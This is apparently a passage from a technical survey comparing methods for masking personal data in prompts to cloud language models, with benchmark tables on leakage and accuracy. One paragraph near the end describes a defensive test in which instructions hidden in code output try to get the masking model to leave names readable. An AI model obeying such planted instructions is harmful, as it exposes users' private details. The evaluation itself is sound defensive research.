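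Substitutes can fail without anyone noticing. If the airline's software changes 14 March to an arbitrary date in June, the model will confidently answer that Brandt can change her flight for free. The placeholder DATE_2 would at least show that the date is missing, so the model could ask for it. If the software fails to restore a name in a letter, a reader would notice PERSON_1 but could mistake Ashley Wise for a real passenger. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), a study of medical records, warns that a realistic identifier could belong to a real person. An invented booking code, for example, could open somebody else's booking.

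*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a better substitute for dates, which is to move all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. If the airline adds 20 days, 10 and 14 March become 30 March and 3 April. The flight is still four days away, so the model can apply the fee rule. The method fails for questions about weekdays or public holidays, and anyone who learns one true date can work out the rest.

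The model also has to keep the placeholders in its answer so that the software can replace them with the original details. Beskorovainyi had two small models write summaries and letters from masked British-style documents, and the software restored all but one placeholder across 760 answers. In Russian, where names change form with their grammatical role, it restored 94.6% of name placeholders correctly for the lower-scoring model. Models also invented placeholders such as ORG_2 for organisations that the document didn't name, which no lookup table can restore. With another tool's longer tags and instructions, one model left out the tags altogether in 25 of 40 answers.

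### Masking only what the question does not need

A different remedy is to mask every personal detail in a prompt except the smallest set needed to answer the question. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this query-unrelated masking in *PII-Bench*. For example, to assess whether someone suits a senior research job, a model needs the person's education and work experience but not their phone number.

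Shen and colleagues compared three strategies on 200 descriptions of people, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Privacy is the share of personal details hidden, and utility combines a language model's rating of each answer with its similarity to the answer for the unmasked prompt:

| Strategy | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mask everything | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Mask only what the question does not need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

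The last row probably assumes a perfect choice of what to mask. The benchmark's descriptions contain 13.3 personal details on average, and 2.3 of them matter to the question, so masking only the other 11 would protect 83% of the details.

Models were much worse than people at making that choice. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o identified the necessary details with an F1 of 0.63, or 0.72 when it combined several attempts at reasoning, while people scored 0.95. On a set of harder examples, GPT-4o's best score was 0.46. These models are from 2024, but the choice has to be made on the sender's side, where only a smaller model may be available. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.41.

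A rule-based detector might help here. When Shen and colleagues gave the models a list of the personal details to choose from, Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose to 0.77 and GPT-4o's to 0.84. They note that such a list is rarely available in practice, but a detector can produce an imperfect one. Jathanna's software makes a simpler choice by rule. If someone asks for restaurants near a street address, it changes the house number by two to eight and leaves the rest readable, unless the message mentions a sensitive subject such as domestic violence.

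Query-aware masking still exposes whatever the question depends on, which may be the most private detail in the prompt. If Brandt asks whether she can fly during chemotherapy, the mention of chemotherapy has to stay in the prompt for the model to answer her question.

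## Rules compared with noise, rewriting and model-proposed masking

Query-aware masking leaves some private details in a prompt by design. Others remain because the detector misses them, and no replacement method can protect a span that was not detected. Yuan and colleagues express this limit as a lower bound on leakage. They also compare rules with random noise, rewriting, and masking in which a local language model proposes the spans.

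### A lower bound on leakage

The bound applies to software that works in two steps. A detector marks spans, then a second program changes those spans and leaves the rest of the text alone. The second program can use placeholders, noise or encryption. If r is the detector's recall,

expected leaked spans ≥ (1 − r) × expected sensitive spans

The proof takes two lines:

1. Every missed span stays readable, so the number of leaked spans in a prompt is at least the number of sensitive spans minus the number of them found.
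2. On average, the detector finds r times the number of sensitive spans, so the average leak is at least (1 − r) times that number.

Suppose each prompt contains ten sensitive spans and the detector's recall is 0.9. On average, one span per prompt stays readable, whether or not the misses are independent. If they are independent, the detector catches all ten spans in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of prompts. If it instead found every span in nine out of ten prompts and none in the tenth, the average would be the same, but 90% of prompts would be fully masked.

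Recall here has to pool the spans from all prompts. If a detector finds the only span in one prompt and five of the nine in another, its pooled recall is 6/10. The prompts average five spans each, so the bound correctly gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 leaked spans per prompt. Averaging the two prompts' separate recalls would give 78% and a leak of only 1.1 spans per prompt.

A better detector can therefore protect more than stronger encryption. If prompts contain ten spans of personal information each, perfect encryption still leaks an average of at least two per prompt when the detector has 80% recall, while plain placeholders can leak as little as half a span when it has 95% recall.

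The assumption that missed text passes through unchanged is not always true. If the detector finds "Brandt" in one sentence but not in the next, code that replaces every "Brandt" in the prompt will hide the missed mention too. A model that rewrites the whole prompt may drop a codename just to shorten a sentence. Yuan and colleagues extend the bound to rewriting by treating detection as implicit in the model. But a span then counts as detected whenever the rewrite happens to remove it, so the bound only restates what leaked.

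### Noise on every character

Another way to avoid the bound is to use no detector. In *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) add noise to every character of a prompt and ask the remote model to repair the text before doing the task. The model can often guess common words. In their example, it repaired "cbrr/MpondenXe" as "correspondence", but when noise turned the name Harlan into "W_rlan", it guessed "Halld".

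The noise draws on 94 printable characters. Each character stays the same with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε) and otherwise becomes one of the other 93 at random. A lower ε means more noise. At ε = 5.5, each character has a 72% chance of staying the same, so the six-character booking code QK7T2M stays unchanged about 14% of the time.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on hospital records and company emails. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly in the hospital records:

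| ε | Chance that a character stays the same | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 49% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 5.0 | 61% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6.0 | 81% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 64.0% | 89.2% |

The researchers recommend ε = 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the noisy text were about 80% similar to summaries of the original, but the model still recovered nearly a fifth of the sensitive words. Presidio's summaries were generally closer to the originals, but any identifier it missed stayed fully readable. The two models tested, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. A stronger model would probably recover more words, and the researchers advise setting ε using the strongest model available.

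The method protects words that are hard to guess, which are not always the sensitive ones. In the airline employee's prompt, it might hide the booking code and the name Ngozi, but a model would probably restore "chemotherapy" and "cardiologist" from a few letters and the context.

Repetition also weakens the protection because each copy of a word gets fresh noise. If the booking code appears five times in an email thread, a reader can line up the copies and take the most common character at each position. At ε = 5.5, this recovers the whole code about 87% of the time.

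The formal guarantee is weak at this setting. Differential privacy limits how much more likely one original can make a given output than another original could. The limit is a factor of e^ε for one character, and the factors multiply across a word. For a six-character code the limit is e³³, or about 200 trillion. This rules out almost nothing, so the measured restoration rates are a better guide to how well the method protects the text.

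### Four ways to protect a prompt

Yuan and colleagues compare four methods that a sender could use with an ordinary hosted model. In one of their test questions, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Each method treats the figures differently:

- **Rules.** The NER library spaCy and hand-written patterns find the figures, and code replaces them with typed placeholders. The price becomes MONEY_2.
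- **Noise on detected spans.** A system called PRISM also finds spans with NER and patterns, but replaces each value with a random one. In this example the price became "admin@clinic.net" and the percentage became "PNC Bank".
- **Whole-query rewriting.** PAPILLON is a form of query delegation, in which a local model paraphrases the entire prompt. The price became "a certain amount", which leaves the cloud model nothing to calculate with.
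- **Model-proposed masking.** In PAAC, a local model proposes spans under a written policy, and fixed code substitutes them. The price becomes MONEY_1.

PAAC's policy is a checklist to which users can add their own entries. For ordinary text, the software then works in four steps:

1. The local model reads the prompt and the checklist, and returns a list of spans with placeholders and a masked version of the prompt.
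2. Code puts the original values back into the masked version and compares the result with the prompt.
3. If the two match exactly, the code accepts the whole list. Otherwise, it keeps only the entries whose values really occur in the prompt.
4. The code replaces every listed value, starting with the longest, so that it handles "Ngozi Brandt" before "Brandt".

The comparison in step 2 catches corrupted text but does not improve recall. If the model does not propose masking Project Heron, restoring the other values still reproduces the prompt exactly, and the codename goes to the provider.

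### Numbers and names in single questions

Two of the tests each isolate one kind of information. The policy hides every number in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and every name in CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. Yuan and colleagues used 100 questions from each, with Gemini 3 Flash as the cloud model and the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the local one. Leakage is the percentage of private items still present in the text sent to the cloud.

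| Method | Accuracy, GSM8K | Leakage, GSM8K | Accuracy, CLUTRR | Leakage, CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without masking | 99.0 | – | 75.3 | – |
| Rules | 86.0 | 9.7 | 67.7 | 39.4 |
| Rules with noise instead of placeholders | 61.7–70.0 | 23.7–25.5 | 62.0–66.3 | 40.4–41.2 |
| PRISM | 42.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 41.5 |
| PAPILLON | 50.7 | 78.2 | 60.0 | 94.1 |
| PAAC | 99.3 | 13.4 | 70.3 | 0.0 |

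In the controlled experiment in the third row, the researchers kept the detector but replaced its placeholders with noise at five settings from ε = 0.5 to 8. Leakage did not fall at any setting. For names, it stayed close to the 39.4% that the rules had missed, as expected from the bound.

Noise increased the leakage of numbers. The rules left 9.7% of the numbers readable, and the noisy versions left about 24%, so roughly one in six of the numbers the rules detected still appeared somewhere in the transmitted text. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the chance that noise returns the original value. Coincidental matches may also contribute. If a problem contains the numbers 3 and 5 and noise changes the 5 into a 3, a search for 3 will find a match even if noise also changed the original 3. This would explain why leakage barely changed with ε, and why it hardly increased for names, which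 rarely coincide.

Noise also harms arithmetic because a wrong number looks usable. Suppose noise changes Alice's bank balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980. A model can subtract them and answer $520, when the correct answer is $234. Placeholders force it to leave the calculation to software that has the real figures. The researchers reached 62% accuracy with noise only by running every calculation twice, once on the noisy numbers and once on the real ones. Without the second run, accuracy on GSM8K was between 1% and 3%.

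PAPILLON's leakage was high mostly because its rewrites changed too little. In the CLUTRR example that Yuan and colleagues give, PAPILLON returned the original question unchanged, including the names.

The rules' 39.4% for names probably overstates how many names NER would miss in ordinary prompts. Every name in the printed CLUTRR examples is in square brackets. In one example, the rules masked Michael but missed Clarence and Emily. A pattern matching any text in square brackets would have caught all three. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that spaCy caught more than 95% of names even in messy messages, although most were familiar English names.

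### Where rules leak less than the model

PAAC leaked more numbers than the rules did on GSM8K, and this was the usual result. Yuan and colleagues report leakage for 17 benchmarks of single questions, and the rules leaked less than PAAC on 14 of them. The table gives some of the largest differences in each direction:

| Benchmark | What the policy hides | Leakage, rules | Leakage, PAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
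| FinQA (company finances) | Numbers | 2.6% | 54.8% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Noun phrases | 1.9% | 43.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Noun phrases | 6.3% | 42.0% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | Names | 39.4% | 0.0% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | Names and numbers | 68.5% | 28.9% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Patient details | 53.9% | 16.6% |

A rule can hide every number or noun phrase, whether or not it matters. A small model that proposes what to mask has to list each one, and probably misses some when a financial table contains dozens. In one HotpotQA example, PAAC sent the entire question to the cloud unchanged.

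These policies are artificial, since hardly anyone needs to hide every noun in a trivia question. The researchers chose them to test how well the cloud model reasons when software hides what the question depends on, and they say that leakage here measures how exhaustively a method masks a category. But an accountant might want to hide every figure in a spreadsheet, and the rules did far better at this kind of masking.

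MedQA is more relevant to the airline prompt because its policy covers past illnesses, symptoms and other background, for which ordinary NER has no category. For example, PAAC replaced "type 2 diabetes mellitus" with a placeholder for a previous condition. The rules left more than half of such details readable. Similarly, in REDACT, language models found far more of the most sensitive items than Presidio did.

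PAAC was more accurate than the rules on all 17 benchmarks, partly because it left more of the question readable. On HotpotQA, it scored 84.0% against the rules' 63.3% while hiding much less. PAAC also uses its local model to check results and write the final answer, which can raise accuracy with any masking method. When the researchers put the rules into PAAC's system, the rules' accuracy on GSM8K rose from 86.0% to 95.3%, closing most of the gap to PAAC's 99.3%.

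### Results for agents

An agent's task is harder to protect because tools keep returning new private values. Yuan and colleagues tested agents on three sets of tasks. Two come from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop, and the third is GAIA, a set of general questions that may require web searches or files. The table shows, as percentages, accuracy without masking, then accuracy and leakage at the strictest privacy setting.

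| Method | Accuracy, airline | Leakage, airline | Accuracy, retail | Leakage, retail | Accuracy, GAIA | Leakage, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 88.7 → 66.7 | 49.9 | 59.6 → 28.4 | 51.5 | 48.3 → 23.3 | 15.1 |
| PRISM | 76.0 → 48.0 | 56.4 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 55.3 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 47.0 |
| PAPILLON | 56.0 → 54.7 | 94.4 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 95.5 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 86.7 |
| PAAC | 84.7 → 64.0 | 15.7 | 89.8 → 58.5 | 16.2 | 58.3 → 31.7 | 20.0 |

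All four methods in the table use ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. PAPILLON lost almost no accuracy at the strictest setting, but also hid almost nothing.

On the airline and retail tasks, PAAC leaked about a third as much as the rules, a gap too large to be chance. On GAIA, which had only 20 tasks in this test, the rules leaked slightly less. In the researchers' significance test, PAAC leaked 5.8 percentage points more there, but the 95% interval ran from 8.5 points less to 20.9 more, so the result doesn't establish which method leaks less.

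Masking reduced accuracy by similar amounts for the two methods. On the three sets of tasks, accuracy fell by 22, 31 and 25 points with the rules and by 21, 31 and 27 points with PAAC. PAAC's higher retail score at the strictest setting thus reflects its much higher score without masking. However, this comparison is not entirely fair to PAAC's masking. When the researchers used the rules inside PAAC's system on the retail tasks, accuracy was only 35.1%, compared with 57.9% for the matching version with PAAC's own masking.

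Another version of PAAC, which plans several steps at once and runs them in parallel, scored 60.0% on GAIA both without masking and at the strictest setting. It leaked 21.0%. On the airline tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 56.7%, so parallel planning doesn't always prevent masking from lowering scores.

### Could better rules close the gap?

Yuan and colleagues built and configured every system in the comparison, including versions of PAPILLON and PRISM that they extended to call tools. Their rules used hand-written patterns for standard formats such as email addresses and phone numbers. But they report that the detector had no labels for order numbers, postal codes or suite numbers, so software often missed or mislabelled them.

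A shop could add a custom pattern for its order numbers if their format is fixed and distinctive. The customer IDs in the researchers' examples, fatima_johnson_7581 and sophia_taylor_9065, both consist of two lower-case names and four digits joined by underscores, so one pattern would match both.

Order numbers cannot account for most of the retail leakage, though. The rules leaked 21.8% at the second-strictest setting, which already covers order numbers, names, addresses and payment details. Leakage reached 51.5% only when the policy added prices and products. The products category includes publicly visible names and descriptions, which a shop that wanted to hide them could copy from its catalogue into a deny list. On the airline tasks, the rules leaked 47.4% even at the second-strictest setting, so the extra categories made little difference.

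PAAC also uses a rule in these tests. The tools in τ²-Bench return customer records with named fields, such as phone and payment_method, and PAAC's code masks the value of any field that the policy covers, without using the language model. Rule-based software could do the same, but Yuan and colleagues describe their baseline only as NER with patterns. Some of the difference on customer-service tasks may therefore come from PAAC having a useful rule that the baseline lacked.

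A separate test shows how far better patterns can go. The researchers ran the detectors on 1,000 texts from AI4Privacy, a collection with labelled personal information. They also asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to write regular expressions from the privacy policy and five sample texts. Each model wrote its patterns once, and the software then used them without any further help from a model. The table shows the percentage of texts in which the information stayed readable:

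| Information | spaCy with hand-written patterns | All three models' patterns combined | PAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Phone numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Dates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Names | 23.0 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| Addresses | 23.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| Identity documents | 17.2 | 13.2 | 3.0 |
| Credentials | 76.9 | 63.0 | 23.4 |
| Overall | 21.1 | 13.3 | 9.7 |

The combined patterns came within four points of PAAC overall and beat it on email addresses, phone numbers, dates and names. But the result for names came mainly from a GPT-5 pattern that matched runs of capitalised words, and 80% of what it masked as names was something else. Credentials, such as usernames and passwords, have no common form, and no set of patterns handled them well. Presidio without custom patterns left 33% to 35% of the information readable overall, depending on its NER model.

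Patterns that a model writes in advance run as fast as other rules, and an auditor can still read them. Like PAAC, however, they cover only what the policy describes. This limit matters because, in RAT-Bench, even GPT-4.1 left many people identifiable when it worked from Presidio's list.

### Another test of rewriting

PAPILLON's poor results don't show that all rewriting fails. *BodhiPromptShield* compared Presidio with a simpler rewriter, an 8-billion-parameter model instructed to remove sensitive content. The study also tested its own masking tool, but neither Presidio nor the rewriter was the researchers' product, which makes the comparison between those two more neutral. They used 300 AI4Privacy documents and 493 records of agents' tasks from a benchmark called PrivacyLens:

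| Method | Identifiers left, AI4Privacy | Identifiers left, PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4% | 11.8% |
| spaCy's NER | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| Presidio | 52.2% | 8.9% |
| Rewriting | 22.1% | 60.3% |

Rewriting left less than half as many identifiers as Presidio in the varied AI4Privacy documents, but almost seven times as many in the PrivacyLens records. Most identifiers in PrivacyLens are email addresses and names with regular forms, which rules detect well. A company would have to test both methods on its own prompts, since the results on one dataset don't predict the results on the other.

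The study also measured what reached the agent's final action, such as an email it sent, in 200 PrivacyLens tasks. Without protection, 13.7% of exact identifiers appeared there. Presidio reduced this to 2.8% and rewriting to 7.2%. A model rated the agent's helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average fell from 2.42 to 2.25 with Presidio and to 2.33 with rewriting. These losses are much smaller than those in τ²-Bench, where an agent often needs the right name, date and order number to complete a task.

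### What an exact-text search misses

Yuan and colleagues count only verbatim leaks, so if a rewriter changed "paediatric cardiologist" to "children's heart specialist", they would count the occupation as hidden.

One of their own examples shows that a typed placeholder may not hide the information either. A quiz question asked for a "19th c." author who wrote about a mansion with seven gables. PAAC replaced the century with YEAR_1 but left the description of the mansion readable. The cloud model identified *The House of the Seven Gables* and gave its year of publication, 1851, as the probable value of YEAR_1. That year is in the masked century, but an exact search would not detect this leak.

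The researchers tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could recover masked values from everything PAAC sent to the cloud. It recovered 0.7% of the numbers in GSM8K and none of the names in CLUTRR or hidden phrases in TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that the placeholders themselves revealed little on those benchmarks. But the families in CLUTRR's puzzles are fictional and don't appear on any hospital web page, so the test can't show how easily a reader could identify someone like Brandt.

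Human readers found a much larger gap in the PrivacyLens records. *BodhiPromptShield* reports that a reader could still learn 9 of 17 sensitive facts after Presidio had processed the text, although only 8.9% of exact identifiers remained in the full set of records. With so few facts, the true rate could be from about 30% to 75%. The facts included people's actions, which a reader can often understand without a name. All four methods are likely to leave such facts in the text when the policy or list covers only identifiers.

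### Problems that a local model adds

A language model can make mistakes that a fixed pattern would not. In one GAIA question about birds in a video, PAAC's local model listed "bird", "camera" and "on" as numbers. Because the lookup table is append-only, the software would replace those words with placeholders for the rest of the task. A company can expect such mistakes more often with a lower-quality local model. In a test on 1,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B made noticeably more substitution errors than the larger Gemini 3 Flash, including lost currency symbols and altered numbers.

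A model may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to mask, such as an attacker's message on a web page telling it to leave all names readable. Yuan and colleagues hid several such instructions, some written with knowledge of PAAC's internal instructions, in the output of code that the agent ran. At most 0.2% of private items leaked as a result. In the hardest case for CLUTRR, the local model that checked this output rejected only 16% of the attacks, but the masking step caught the names that model had copied in the other 84%.

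This result depends partly on when the private values first appear. All the names were in the user's original question, so PAAC had entered them in its lookup table before any attack arrived. A name that first appeared in a later web page or database record would not have that protection. An NER model can make errors on unusual text too, but it only assigns labels and has no general ability to follow instructions.

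Running the local model also takes time. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, local processing took 47 seconds for an average airline task. About 30 of those seconds went to masking the first prompt, which was long because it contained the customer's whole record. A short GSM8K question took about 17 seconds in total, whereas the regular expressions in Stantchev's payment filter almost always finished within 0.02 milliseconds.

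The table lists the main failures of each method. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested adding noise to every character only on summaries, so the entries on using that method with agents are inferred from how it works.

| Failure | Rules | Noise on detected spans | Whole-query rewriting | Model-proposed masking | Noise on every character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single query:** leaves a value with a known format | Rarely, with a tested pattern | As often as rules, or more | Often, but varies by text | Sometimes, especially in long lists | Sometimes, by chance or repair |
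| **Single query:** leaves a kind of information that no list names | Usually | Usually | Varies | Often, unless the written policy covers it | Mostly if the words are common |
| **Single query:** damages the answer | When it depends on a hidden value | Often, with plausible wrong values | When details disappear | When it depends on a hidden value | When the model can't repair ordinary words |
| **Agent:** leaks at the strictest setting | 15–52% | 47–56% | 87–96% | 16–20% | Not tested |
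| **Agent:** can't pass the right value to a tool | Rarely, if placeholders survive | Unless software keeps the real values and reruns calculations | Often, because the paraphrase drops details | Rarely, if placeholders survive | Often, because codes change |
| **Agent:** obeys hidden instructions to stop masking | No | No | Possible, not tested | Possible, at most 0.2% leaked in tests | No |
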